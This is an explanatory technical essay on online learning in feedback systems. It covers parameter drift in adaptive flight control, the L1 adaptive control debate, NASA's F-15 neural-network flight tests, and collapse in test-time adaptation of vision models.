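When the Rohrs machine is at rest, its output is twice the command, so *y* = 2(*fr* − *ky*). The output equals the target whenever the gains satisfy *f* = 0.5 + *k*. Two such pairs are *k* = 0.65, *f* = 1.15 and *k* = 20, *f* = 20.5. With a constant target, both give a perfect result at rest and cannot be distinguished from the data, but the second pair makes the system unstable. A small disturbance is enough to push the gains along the line *f* = 0.5 + *k* from the first pair to the second.

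Data that do pin down every parameter are called persistently exciting. Formally, if *w* is the list of signals that the parameters multiply, there must be a time span *T* and a positive number α such that

∫ *ww*ᵀ d*t* ≥ α*I*

over every interval of length *T*, where *I* is the identity matrix. In plain terms, the signals must keep varying in every direction that matters. A constant target determines one parameter and a sine wave determines two. Åström showed that a sine wave of low frequency, strong enough to outweigh the noise, removes the difficulty in the counterexample. Where the target cannot be chosen, engineers can add small test movements, or monitor the excitation and switch adaptation off when the data are poor. Åström summed this up as "don't fit a model to bad data".

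Rohrs and colleagues were less hopeful, because the wave at 16.1 radians per second made the loop unstable even though it counts as sufficiently exciting by the usual measure. The excitation has to lie at frequencies where the model is accurate, and even then the modelling error that the controller tolerates "may be extremely small". In practice, the gains may drift furthest when an aircraft is holding a steady course in calm air, because such flight produces very little informative data.

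Sometimes the gains drift until the loop begins to oscillate, the oscillation supplies the information the controller was missing, and the gains jump abruptly back to sensible values. This is called bursting. In *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control*, Xargay, Hovakimyan and colleagues (2010) produced bursting with a small drone whose adaptive controller modified the turn-rate commands to a commercial autopilot. They inserted artificial unmodelled dynamics, harsher than those of Rohrs, between the aircraft and the controller. In simulation with the real autopilot hardware, the controller followed slow turn commands well. At 1 radian per second it burst for about 20 seconds, commanding turn rates of up to 100° per second, then settled on new gains and resumed tracking. At 1.6 radians per second the gains drifted and the system became unstable.

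Another of their simulations shows that a controller's earlier operation can change how it responds to the same disturbance. They added a lightly damped bending mode, like that of a flexible wing, and then a steady vibration in the feedback signal. The controller shook for 10 seconds and recovered. They turned the vibration off, then turned it on again 20 seconds later. The second time, the gains drifted at once and the system went unstable, a failure that a test ending after the first recovery would have missed.

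In actual flight the gains also drifted with the artificial dynamics in place, and they diverged slowly even without them.

### Repairs

Control theorists responded by changing the adaptation rule. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that many of the modifications now in use began as protection against unmodelled dynamics, and that the resulting guarantees are often no longer global, meaning they hold only from some starting conditions. The drawbacks of each change are easy to see in the small system.

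A dead zone stops adaptation while the error is small. Suppose the noise never exceeds 0.1 and the lags don't matter. With *k* at 2 or more, the noise can move *y* by at most 0.2, so the reading stays within 0.3. If *k* changes only when the reading is larger than 0.3, the drift ends. But the designer must know the size of the noise, because the drift can start again if the noise doubles. The controller also doesn't adapt to a real change in the machine until that change pushes the reading out of the zone.

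Leakage counters drift by pulling the gain steadily back towards zero: *k*′ = *gy*² − σ*k*. With σ = 0.01 per second, the noise in the example can sustain a gain of only about 1, far below the limit. But the leak can also lower the gain below the level needed for stability. After an upset of 1 with no noise, *y* stays near zero for about three and a half minutes while *k* leaks from 2.4 to 0.3. Then *y*, which has been growing since *k* fell below 1, surges to about 0.7 with no new upset. Further surges follow, a behaviour called bursting, and the system finally settles at *y* = 0.1 or −0.1, so leakage removes the guarantee that the error disappears.

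A variant called e-modification makes the leak proportional to the error, so the leak stops when tracking is perfect. Xargay and colleagues found that e-modification kept their drone stable in flight with the artificial dynamics, but the drone could no longer follow even the constant part of the turn command.

Projection keeps the parameters inside a fixed set, as PX4 does with its hover thrust. If *k* is capped at 10, noise cannot destabilize the small system, because the gain can rise only to a stable value. To rely on this limit, the designer has to know that *a* will always stay below 10 and that the lags will not grow. If each lag lengthened from 0.1 to 0.15 seconds, a gain of 10 would make the system unstable.

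Of these repairs, projection most directly addresses the counterexample. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proved that with projection all signals stay bounded, for any target, for a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes Rohrs's. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* (Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues) gives a robustness result for linear machines with more than one state, provided sensors measure every state. However, bounded signals do not guarantee accurate control, because an aircraft that oscillates for ever within fixed limits also has bounded signals.

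The simplest change is to slow adaptation by lowering *g*, but this raises the state's peak. The constant quantity found earlier implies that the state peaks at √(*y*₀² + (*k*₀ − *a*)²/*g*) as *k* passes *a*. The table uses the earlier example, with an upset of 1, *k* starting at 0 and the same noise.

| Adaptation rate *g* | Peak of *y* | Gain after the upset | Time for noise to push the gain to 16.2 |
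|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 39 hours |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 23 minutes |
| 100 | 1.0 | 11.0 | 5 seconds |

Slow adaptation delays the drift but doesn't stop it, and lets the upset grow tenfold before the controller brings it under control. Fast adaptation is worse than the last row shows, because the formulas for the peaks and settled gains leave out the lags. While the lags delay the correction, the gain would rise past 16.2 in less than 0.2 seconds.

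Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985), in *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*, proved a condition under which slow adaptation is stable. By the mid-1980s the usual advice was therefore to adapt slowly. The drone flights also support this advice. When Xargay and colleagues raised the adaptation rates by half, the gains drifted for a while and then diverged 110 seconds into the recording. However, slow adaptation doesn't suit an aircraft that has just lost part of a wing, because it must adapt quickly.

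### The dispute over L1 adaptive control

Naira Hovakimyan, Chengyu Cao and others developed L1 adaptive control to remove this trade-off. According to the University of Illinois' *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control*, the method separates adaptation from robustness, so designers can make the controller adapt as fast as they like and still guarantee a tolerance for time delay. The method is named after the L1 norm used in its proofs.

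The idea is to estimate quickly but act smoothly. In the small system, suppose the designer wants *y*′ = −*my*. The machine's equation can be rewritten as

*y*′ = −*my* + [*u* + (*a* + *m*)*y*]

so the command should cancel (*a* + *m*)*y*. A predictor runs alongside the machine, and its errors drive a very fast estimate θ of *a* + *m*. A standard adaptive controller would apply −θ*y* directly. The L1 controller first passes it through a low-pass filter of bandwidth *c*, which removes rapid changes:

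*u*′ = −*c*(*u* + θ*y*).

In the drone tests, the adaptation rate was 30,000 and the filter's bandwidth was 0.6 radians per second. With the artificial dynamics in place, the L1 controller stayed stable where standard MRAC had failed. When the researchers let MRAC go unstable in flight and then switched to L1, the aircraft recovered in about 1.5 seconds. The L1 controller did not follow turn commands that were too fast for its filter, but its accuracy fell gradually as the commands got faster, much as the theory predicts.

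Ortega and Panteley (2014), in *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1–"Adaptive" Control*, offered a deflating explanation. Their argument takes only a few lines in the small system. Let θ = *a* + *m* + ε, where ε is the error in the estimate. Then

*u*′ = −*c*[*u* + (*a* + *m*)*y*] − *c*ε*y*.

The machine's own equation shows that the bracket equals *y*′ + *my*. Substituting and adding up over time gives, apart from a constant,

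*u* = −*cy* − *cm*∫*y* d*t* − *c*∫ε*y* d*t*.

The first two terms are a proportional-integral (PI) controller, a fixed controller that is standard in industry. The designer chooses its gains, *c* and *cm*, and the unknown *a* no longer appears. Ortega and Panteley proved the equivalent result for linear machines with any number of states. They also proved that ε*y* goes to zero if the signals stay bounded, and that if the PI controller does not stabilise the machine, the L1 controller does not either. They are not surprised that L1 works in practice, since PI controllers are robust.

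If that is right, it also explains why the L1 controller was the predictable one. The small controller's gain retains the effect of every past disturbance. An L1 controller on a linear machine keeps almost nothing of what it learned and returns to the same fixed controller after each disturbance, so its long-term behaviour hardly depends on its history.

In *L1-Adaptive control*, Ioannou, Annaswamy and colleagues (2014) found that, for a simple machine whose states are all measured, the filter worsened performance and the guaranteed stability margins compared with standard MRAC. They also argued that very high adaptation rates risk numerical instability and reduce robustness to unmodelled dynamics, which contradicts the method's main claim.

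Hovakimyan's group replied on its University of Illinois website that the theoretical claims in this paper were "plainly wrong". It said much the same of a related article by Ortega and Panteley, and linked to separate rebuttals of both. The statement itself contains no technical argument. The group explains its position more fully in its Q&A, where it agrees that an L1 controller can be derived from a PI controller in a simple case, by feeding the prediction error to the integrator and adding the filter. It claims that the L1 controller compensates faster when the unknowns change rapidly. It also says that the filter sets the trade-off between performance and robustness, and that the best way to choose the filter is still an open question.

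*Comparison of Architectures and Robustness of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers and L1 Adaptive Controllers* (Kharisov, Hovakimyan and Åström, 2014) acknowledges that when the controllers adapt only to a disturbance at the input, the whole loop is linear and "it may not be appropriate to call the controllers adaptive".

Ortega and Panteley's proof covers linear machines with constant unknown parameters and all states measured, so it doesn't rule out the benefit that the developers claim for nonlinear or rapidly changing machines. The Q&A cites flights of a subscale NASA transport aircraft beyond the stall, with one set of control parameters throughout. The flights don't establish this benefit, because a well-chosen fixed controller might have done as well. Xargay and colleagues jammed the drone's left aileron in simulation and later released it. The L1 controller recovered in 15 seconds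 both times. Standard MRAC took about 20 seconds after the jam and went unstable after the release. With e-modification, it took 35 seconds after the jam and 50 after the release. The commercial autopilot, with no adaptive controller added, regained almost full performance about 20 seconds after the jam. Xargay and colleagues didn't test a PI controller with gains matched to the L1 filter, which is the comparison needed to assess the criticism.

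### Proofs that state a tolerance

A stability proof is more useful to an engineer if it includes a figure for how much model error the controller can tolerate. Gain margins provide that figure for fixed linear controllers. Dydek points out that they apply to an adaptive controller only once its parameters have settled, whereas aircraft are most likely to meet large disturbances while the parameters are still changing. Dydek computed margins for that phase numerically, by finding how much parameter error, structural bending or time delay the system could tolerate at different adaptation rates, so these margins are established only for the cases computed.

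A theorem can also supply a tolerance, but it may be too small to be useful. *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (2021) discusses a 1988 solution to the general problem of designing adaptive controllers that amplify disturbances by only a finite factor. The factor grows so quickly with the designer's uncertainty that the result guarantees only "a negligible amount of robustness".

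Computers can take over part of the search for a proof. In *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, Tiwari fixed the general form of the Lyapunov function and had software look for coefficients that work. For the small system, one might supply *V* = *py*² + *q*(*k* − *b*)² and let the program find *p*, *q* and *b*. Tiwari also gave the software a template for the assumptions, so it searched for conditions under which the guarantee holds. Engineers can check the resulting certificate independently or turn it into a runtime monitor, which would help with the Rohrs problem because it could report when the machine stops meeting the proof's conditions. Scale was the main obstacle. Tiwari wrote that the automated tools of the time sometimes couldn't handle models with only five variables. A neural network adds a variable for every weight that changes.

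A theorem from October 2026 addresses networks directly. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) lets the real machine differ from the model at each step by an error η, as long as

|η| ≤ δ(1 + ‖*Y*‖ + ‖*U*‖)

where *Y* and *U* collect the measured outputs and commands used by the model. The error may thus grow with the signals, as the effect of an unmodelled lag does. Stability holds for every δ up to a threshold δ₀. If the model is a neural network, a deeper or wider one may fit the machine better and so reduce η. But it can also react more sharply to small changes in its inputs, which lowers δ₀. A designer could therefore improve the model and end up with less protection. The paper leaves open how δ₀ depends on the size of the network, so for now the theorem cannot tell an engineer how large a network to fly.

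## NASA's F-15 with a neural network that learned in flight

In 2006 NASA let a neural network adjust a fighter aircraft's controls while test pilots flew it. The network had only 23 changing weights. NASA wanted its Intelligent Flight Control System to keep a damaged aircraft flyable without first working out what had broken. The test aircraft was a heavily modified F-15B with canards, small extra wings ahead of the main ones.

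### The first generation learned but did not steer

The system's first generation used indirect adaptation. A network trained on the ground supplied the aircraft's derivatives, which measure effects such as how strongly the nose pitches when the angle of attack rises by one degree. The controller computed its gains from these derivatives. The ground-trained network stayed fixed in flight, while a separate program estimated the same derivatives from flight data. A second network learned the differences between the two sets of values and stored them by flight condition for later use.

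Williams reports in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* that engineers had trained the fixed network on data for square engine nozzles, but the aircraft had round ones. They discovered the error only after flights in 1999, and later left it in place to test whether online learning would detect it.

In the summer of 2003 the learning network ran in flight, but its output went only to recorders and the control room. During two 15-second automatic manoeuvres, the estimation program corrected the main pitching derivative by 0.0025 and 0.0024, a change of more than 50%. Its vertical-force corrections were less consistent; one was 0.0017 in the first manoeuvre and 0.0030 in the second. When Williams then put the corrections into a simulator, the predicted pitch handling improved from Level 2 (flyable with extra effort) to Level 1 (satisfactory).

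Flying with the learning element running but disconnected from the controls was safe and showed that its estimates were roughly right, but these flights could not show how the aircraft would behave once the corrections affected its motion.

### How the 2006 network corrected the controller

The second generation used direct adaptation and did steer. It worked in four steps:

1. A reference model, as in the MH-96, turned the pilot's stick movement into a target rotation.
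2. A simplified model of the aircraft, run backwards, calculated which control surface movements would produce that rotation.
3. A conventional compensator added a correction based on the error, its running sum and its rate of change.
4. Three small networks, for pitch, roll and yaw, added a further correction.

Each network was a weighted sum, *w*₁*b*₁ + *w*₂*b*₂ + …, where the *b*s are inputs and the *w*s are weights. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) lists seven inputs for pitch: the pitch command, the present and accumulated pitch errors, the roll and yaw commands, the angle of attack and a constant. A weight on the pitch command has the same effect as changing the controller's gain. The constant lets the network re-trim the aircraft. A weight on the roll command moves the pitch controls whenever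 the pilot rolls, which helps if damage has made the two motions interfere with each other.

The weights changed 80 times a second by the rule

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *G*(*eb* + *L*|*e*|*w*) Δ*t*

where *e* is the compensator's error signal, *G* the adaptation rate and Δ*t* 0.0125 seconds. The term with *L* is e-modification, the leak that stops when the error does. The designers also used two other repairs from adaptive control theory, dead zones and fixed limits on the weights. They set each dead zone at 120% of the error that a healthy aircraft showed in fairly aggressive simulated flying, so the network would leave a healthy aircraft alone.

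### Why testing before flight could not settle the matter

Under US certification rules, software in service must behave as it did in testing. The F-15's network met this requirement in one sense, because the same starting weights and inputs always produced the same outputs. But the inputs reflected turbulence, damage and the pilot's habits, and they changed the weights during flight. Ten minutes into a flight, the aircraft was using weights that nobody had tested, although the code had not changed. Pilots might also need to restart the learning in mid-flight, from conditions that no test had covered.

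Engineers couldn't test every possible version of the network either. Even if each of its 23 weights could take only ten values, there would be 10²³ versions. A computer running a million simulated flights a second would need about three billion years to try each one once.

The designers had a Lyapunov proof that the errors and weights would stay bounded. But *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, by Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, points out that the theory does not give the size of the error bound or the time needed to reach it. A pilot needs to know both. The paper concludes that simulation remains essential, although it can never prove that errors are absent.

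Later flights showed that the aircraft's response depended on what the network had already learned. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes tests that made the aircraft less stable. The pilot flew a set series of manoeuvres ending in a frequency sweep, which involves moving the stick back and forth faster and faster. When the pilot repeated the sweep, the network's weights kept changing and one reached its limit. The aircraft now followed the reference model more closely, but the higher gain had reduced the safety margin at high frequencies, where the control system can start to shake the airframe.

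### Authority limits and disengagement

The network ran on a single computer, while the aircraft's main flight controls had four redundant channels. The engineers most feared a hardover, a fault that rapidly drives a command to an extreme and holds it there. The pilots required that disengaging the network never jolt the aircraft by more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways.

*Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, describes two layers of protection. The first was an envelope, a set range of altitude, speed, angle of attack, rotation and acceleration. If the aircraft left it, the conventional controller took over. In a simulated pitch hardover, the network was disengaged at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. In a roll hardover, the network stayed engaged because the sideways acceleration remained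 within its limit.

The second layer, called the floating limiter, watched the network's commands instead of the aircraft's motion:

1. It placed a window around the current command. Inside the window, the command could change as fast as the network liked.
2. The window slowly re-centred itself on the command, so the network could make a large correction if it did so gradually.
3. If the command reached the edge, the limiter held it there, told the network to stop learning and started a timer.
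4. If the command stayed at the edge for 0.1 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll or yaw, the conventional controller took over. Crossing a fixed outer limit had the same effect at once.

With the floating limiter, the simulated pitch hardover peaked at about 2.3 g. The limiter distinguishes a transient from a fault by how long the command pushes in one direction. It cannot detect a harmful correction that builds up slowly, or one that swings back and forth inside the window.

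Its settings also relied on information that the crew of a damaged aircraft would not have. The engineers wanted a tight limit before a failure, a looser one for three seconds afterwards and a third once the aircraft had settled, and they chose the values to suit the type and size of the failure. They could do this because they injected the failures themselves, which also meant that disengaging gave the pilots back a healthy aircraft. Even so, Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that the team ruled out larger tail failures because the switch back would have been too violent.

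The team also wanted an onboard monitor for stress on the airframe, but the model needed more memory than the flight computer had. Bomben and colleagues later judged that the model would have been too inaccurate anyway. Instead, the engineers simulated a hardover at every half-second of each planned manoeuvre, or 40 runs for a 20-second manoeuvre. They generally did not fly a test if any run took the load above 80% of the design limit.

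In flight, the floating limiter disengaged the network a few times, only when the pilots flew aggressively.

### Where learning helped and where it hurt

NASA simulated two kinds of damage. In one, engineers changed how the canards responded to angle of attack, which made the aircraft less stable in pitch. In the other, they froze the left stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll. Pulling the stick back then produced about half the usual pitching force and made the aircraft roll faster than it pitched.

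Learning helped with the canard failures and, as with the Zurich drone, it helped most where the fixed controller was weakest. In the most severe case that NASA flew both with and without learning, learning increased how far the loop's gain could fall before the aircraft became unstable from 18% to 44%. It also raised the phase margin, which measures tolerance for delay, from 17° to 46°. In the mildest case in this series, the phase margin stayed at 47° and the tolerable fall in gain rose only from 46% to 52%.

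The results with a frozen stabilator were mixed. The table shows pilots' ratings for holding a precise position beside another aircraft. They used the Cooper-Harper scale, which rates handling from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). Ratings below 4 count as Level 1, and a 7 is Level 3, a major deficiency. Pilot B rated pitch and roll separately when learning was on.

| Stabilator frozen at | Pilot | Learning off | Learning on |
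|---|---|---|---|
| Its trim position | A | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 |
| Its trim position | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2° from trim | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2° from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4° from trim | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4° from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Pilot A said the aircraft no longer felt sluggish with the 2° failure. With the same failure and software, Pilot B got into a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's mistimed corrections keep the aircraft swinging. Pilot B had more trouble when tracking a target through a 3 g turn. With the 2° failure, learning worsened the precise-tracking rating from 2.5 to 6 in pitch and from 3 to 6 in roll.

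These few ratings came from two pilots, who were also adapting. Pilot A's rating for the first failure improved from 5 to 3 between flights without help from the network. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that the pilot had unconsciously begun to move the stick diagonally to cancel the unwanted roll. This also altered the network's data, because pitch and roll now changed together. The pilot and the network were both learning to correct the same fault, each without direct information about what the other had learned.

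To find the cause of the oscillation, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes froze the weights recorded at the end of each flight and put them into a linear model of the aircraft. With learning off, the aircraft responded to small movements in almost the same way under all three stabilator failures, so the differences had to come from the weights. On Pilot B's flight with the 2° failure, a weight of 0.33 fed roll commands into pitch. This reduced the unwanted pitching but distorted the roll response. When they set the weight to zero in the model, the roll response looked normal again.

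Another weight could have repaired the roll response without this loss. Moving it from −0.15 to −0.5 restored the response in the model. The network never made this change on the damaged aircraft because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, even during the oscillation. The dead zone had prevented needless learning on a healthy aircraft, and shrinking it would make the network more sensitive to small, harmless errors.

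### Monitoring the inputs, the learning and the outputs

The limiter checked for runaway commands, while other researchers worked on monitors to evaluate the learning itself. In *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues tested two of these monitors on a simulator with one of the first generation's learning networks. Five seconds into each ten-second run, they simulated either a left stabilator jammed at 3° or the loss of half the right aileron.

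The first was a novelty detector, which checks whether the network's data resemble normal flight. It uses support vector data description, a method that finds the smallest sphere around a set of normal examples. If the sphere has centre *a* and radius *R*, a new point *z* counts as normal when

‖*z* − *a*‖² ≤ *R*².

Flight data rarely fill a sphere, so the method measures the similarity of two points as exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖²/*s*²), which lets the boundary follow the shape of the data. Liu and colleagues drew the boundary from 800 points, or 40 seconds of normal flight. Each point combined sensor readings with the errors in three derivatives. Novelty was highest after each failure, and higher for the lost aileron than for the jammed stabilator.

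The detector evaluates each point separately, so it cannot distinguish a transient from a lasting failure unless engineers add a rule about duration. It may flag a harmless but unfamiliar flight condition as novel, and it misses faults whose data stay inside the boundary. Engineers can widen the boundary to reduce false alarms, but the detector then misses more real outliers. Liu and colleagues suggest using the detector to decide which data may enter the network. It could not block everything novel, though, because the network has to learn from the unfamiliar data that damage produces.

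The second monitor tracked four Lyapunov-like functions, which measured how badly the network fitted its data and should fall towards zero as it learns. All four were near zero before each failure and spiked when it happened. They returned almost to zero within about 50 frames (2.5 seconds) with the jammed stabilator, but took longer with the damaged aileron.

This monitor can distinguish a transient from a failure to learn, because only the transient dies away. But this takes time, and someone has to decide how long an aircraft can safely wait. The monitor also doesn't show whether the network has learned the right thing or should still be learning. The roll weights barely moved during Pilot B's oscillation, so a monitor that checked only for unsettled learning in the roll network would have detected no problem.

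The third approach estimates confidence in the network's output. The first generation had a simple form of this. Its estimation program checked each derivative for uncertainty, information content and persistence, and the network learned only from estimates that passed. For the second generation, NASA's Ames Research Center built the Confidence Tool, which uses Bayesian statistics to calculate how uncertain the output is. For a weighted sum the idea is simple. If the matrix *P* describes the uncertainty in the weights, the resulting variance of the output is

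*b*ᵀ*Pb*

where *b* is the list of inputs. The variance is large when the inputs differ from those that earlier data covered. If it rises after a failure and then shrinks as data arrive, the network is probably learning. If it stays high, the network hasn't settled on an answer. Engineers could use this signal to start or stop adaptation.

NASA tried the tool on the F-15. Jacklin's slides in *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* (2006) show high confidence and small control errors with a stabilator frozen 2° from trim. But Jacklin and colleagues warn that the tool cannot distinguish the best solution from one that is only better than its neighbours, so it can report high confidence in a poor answer.

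None of these monitors measures how close the whole loop is to instability or how the pilot is reacting to it, and the 2006 flights had problems with both. The adaptation rule didn't measure the stability margin either. Bosworth notes that it could respond to a shrinking margin only after oscillations had begun.

### The revised network and the move to simpler controllers

NASA's engineers traced much of the trouble to feeding the network the compensator's output, which was calculated from the same error that drove the learning (Burken, Hanson and colleagues, *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*). The two signals usually had the same sign, so their product pushed the weight in one direction, much as *y*² kept raising the gain in the small controller with the stability proof. A delay of 50 to 63 milliseconds between the network and the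 flight computer left errors that no weight could remove. The weight therefore kept growing until the aircraft oscillated, and the oscillation made the weight grow faster. The designers had needed large dead zones and tight weight limits to contain this growth.

The revised network no longer received the compensator's output. It had one dead zone for each axis instead of one for each input, and its weights decayed slowly unless the data kept supporting them. It also learned more slowly during violent manoeuvres, by replacing the adaptation rate *G* with

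*G*/(1 + *b*ᵀ*Rb*)

where *R* is a matrix that the designers choose. With the stabilator frozen at trim, the average rating for precise formation flying was 4 without learning, 5 with the original network and 3 with the revised one. When the pilot rolled from one bank angle to another, the largest error in roll rate was about 14° per second without learning, about the same or worse with the original network, and 7° per second with the revision. Burken and colleagues caution that a definitive rating would need more data.

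The revised network was simpler mainly because it had fewer thresholds to tune and no longer fed the compensator's output back into its own learning. The number of inputs fell only from 23 to 22. In the view of Bomben and colleagues, the extensive tuning that the original had needed for particular failures "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure". They also found that the conventional controller handled many of the simulated failures well on its own, which made the network's contribution hard to measure.

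NASA later tested simpler adaptive controllers on an F/A-18, tail number 853, which Bosworth had listed for further adaptive research. Simpler controllers are easier to predict because they have fewer possible settings. If a controller has two adapting gains and each is tried at ten values, engineers can test all 100 combinations. They would still have to check how changes in the gains affect the loop, as the Rohrs counterexample showed. But a simpler controller can compensate for fewer kinds of damage. Bomben and colleagues found that the F-15 needed explicit connections between pitch and roll to cope with a frozen stabilator, and a controller without those connections could not learn them in flight. Engineers who choose a simpler design are therefore deciding in advance which kinds of damage the aircraft will be able to adapt to.

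## Vision models that adapt to what the camera sees

The F-15's network learned from an error that instruments could measure, but a camera doesn't measure a vision model's errors. When fog sets in and the model starts to mistake lorries for buildings, the images come with no labels to correct it. Test-time adaptation is a family of methods that let a model keep learning from these unlabelled images as it processes them. This puts online learning in the first stage of the decision loop, sensing.

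### Tent: learning from confidence

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, proposed the method on which many later ones build. It starts with an ordinary image classifier, which gives each possible class a probability *p*, and measures the classifier's uncertainty by its entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class is equally likely. Wang and colleagues found that on corrupted images, predictions with low entropy were wrong less often, and that heavier corruption raised the entropy. They therefore used entropy as a substitute for the missing labels:

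1. The model takes in a batch of images, 64 at a time in the tests on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.
2. Inside the network, normalisation layers rescale each signal *x* by the batch's own mean μ and standard deviation σ, giving *x̄* = (*x* − μ)/σ. This can cancel part of a change that affects every image, such as a loss of contrast.
3. Each layer then applies a scale *s* and a shift *b*, giving *sx̄* + *b*, and the model makes its predictions.
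4. Tent works out which small changes to *s* and *b* would have lowered the entropy of those predictions, and makes them before the next batch.

The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the model's parameters, and the rest stay fixed. On ImageNet-C, a standard test with 15 kinds of image corruption, Tent had an error rate of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for a model that only recalculated μ and σ.

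Tent made accuracy worse on one distribution shift. A model trained on handwritten digits misread 71.3% of photographed house numbers before adaptation and 79.8% after. Tent reinforced the model's own answers, most of which were wrong from the start.

### How a model becomes confidently wrong

With only two classes, one can write down what Tent does to a prediction. Let *p* be the probability of one class and *z* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) the model's score for it, which is positive when the model favours that class. If Tent could adjust *z* directly, each update would change it by

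η *z p*(1 − *p*)

where η is the adaptation rate. A positive score rises and a negative score falls, so the model becomes surer of whatever it already favoured. The true answer does not appear in the formula.

Wang and colleagues recognised that optimising a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to give all the probability to the leading class. To avoid this, they optimised the predictions for a whole batch of images together, through parameters that all the images share. But the model can still reach a trivial solution by assigning every image in the batch to the same class.

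Suppose a car's camera supplies three images, two of empty road and one with a pedestrian. The model rates the road as empty with probabilities of 70%, 70% and 40%, so it is right about all three. Let the only adjustable parameter be a shift *b*, added to all three scores. The two empty-road images together push *b* up more than the pedestrian image pushes it down. If Tent processes this batch repeatedly, adding up the three pushes with η = 1, the model rates the pedestrian image as 56% likely to be empty road after two updates and 91% after six. Over those six updates the average entropy falls from 0.63 to 0.18, which is an improvement by the only measure Tent uses.

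Real networks have thousands of shared parameters and rarely fail this simply, but the imbalance in the example is realistic, since a car sees far more empty road than pedestrians. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) lists three conditions that such methods may depend on: the classes appear equally often, all the images have the same kind of shift, and images arrive in batches. Any of these can fail outdoors. A common precaution is to learn only from confident predictions, but *Matching High-Dimensional Geometric Quantiles for Test-Time Adaptation of Transformers and Convolutional Networks* (2026) points out that some shifts cause confident errors, which adaptation then reinforces.

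### Millions of images and a periodic reset

Early tests were poorly suited to finding this problem because researchers restored the original weights before each new corruption. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark called Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), in which models adapt without interruption to streams of 7.5 million images, ten times as long as the previous benchmark. Each image has two corruptions, one fading out while the other grows, much as fog might turn to rain. Press and colleagues adjusted the mixture so that a model that never adapts would score about 34% throughout the easy streams, 17% throughout the medium ones and 2% throughout the hard ones. Each level has nine streams, which combine three speeds of change with three orderings of the corruptions. They define collapse as accuracy falling below that of the unadapted original.

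Press and colleagues also tested methods with built-in protection. CoTTA resets a random 0.1% of its weights at every step. EATA learns only from confident and varied predictions, and penalises weights that stray from their original values. ETA is EATA without the penalty. RDumb, the method they proposed, is ETA with all its weights restored after every 1,000 batches.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
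|---|---|---|---|
| Never adapts | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Recalculates μ and σ only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

On the older, shorter benchmark, ETA had scored 43.8%, against 18.0% for the unadapted model, with no sign of collapse. A drone test that ended after the first vibration, from which the drone recovered, would likewise have missed its failure at the next. EATA avoided collapse in the table, but with a vision transformer, a different type of network, it scored 38.5% on the medium streams, against 42.0% without adaptation.

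The two simplest methods that continue to outperform the original model both rely only on recent data. Recalculating μ and σ uses only the current batch. RDumb discards what it has learned every 1,000 batches, or 64,000 images. This loses little accuracy because ETA reaches its best accuracy on a new corruption after about 12,500 images. In a separate test, reset intervals from 500 to 2,000 batches gave similar accuracy, between 46.0% and 46.7%.

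A periodic reset restores some of the long-range predictability that online learning takes away, because the weights then depend only on the images recorded since the last reset. It also undoes harmful changes even if no one has noticed them, which is useful because the failure is hard to detect. Press and colleagues found that the weights of a collapsing model grow very large, but only after it has lost its accuracy.

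### Newer methods and better-timed resets

Collapse is still common among recent methods. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) tested several on the CCC streams in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*. PALM, published in 2025, scored 0.7% on the medium streams, compared with 16.9% for the unadapted model. REM, also from 2025, did well with a vision transformer on the easy and medium streams but scored only 11.0% on the hard ones, compared with 14.8% without adaptation.

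Many methods try to slow the drift with a teacher, a second copy of the model that supplies the answers from which the adapting copy, the student, learns. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's:

teacher(new) = 0.999 × teacher(old) + 0.001 × student

Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, found that this only delays collapse. The original weights contribute 37% of the average after 1,000 updates and less than 0.005% after 10,000. By then the teacher has absorbed the student's errors and passes them back to the student. Sójka and colleagues stopped this feedback by freezing the teacher, which raised CoTTA's accuracy on CCC from 8.3% to 26.3%, compared with 16.8% for a model that never adapts.

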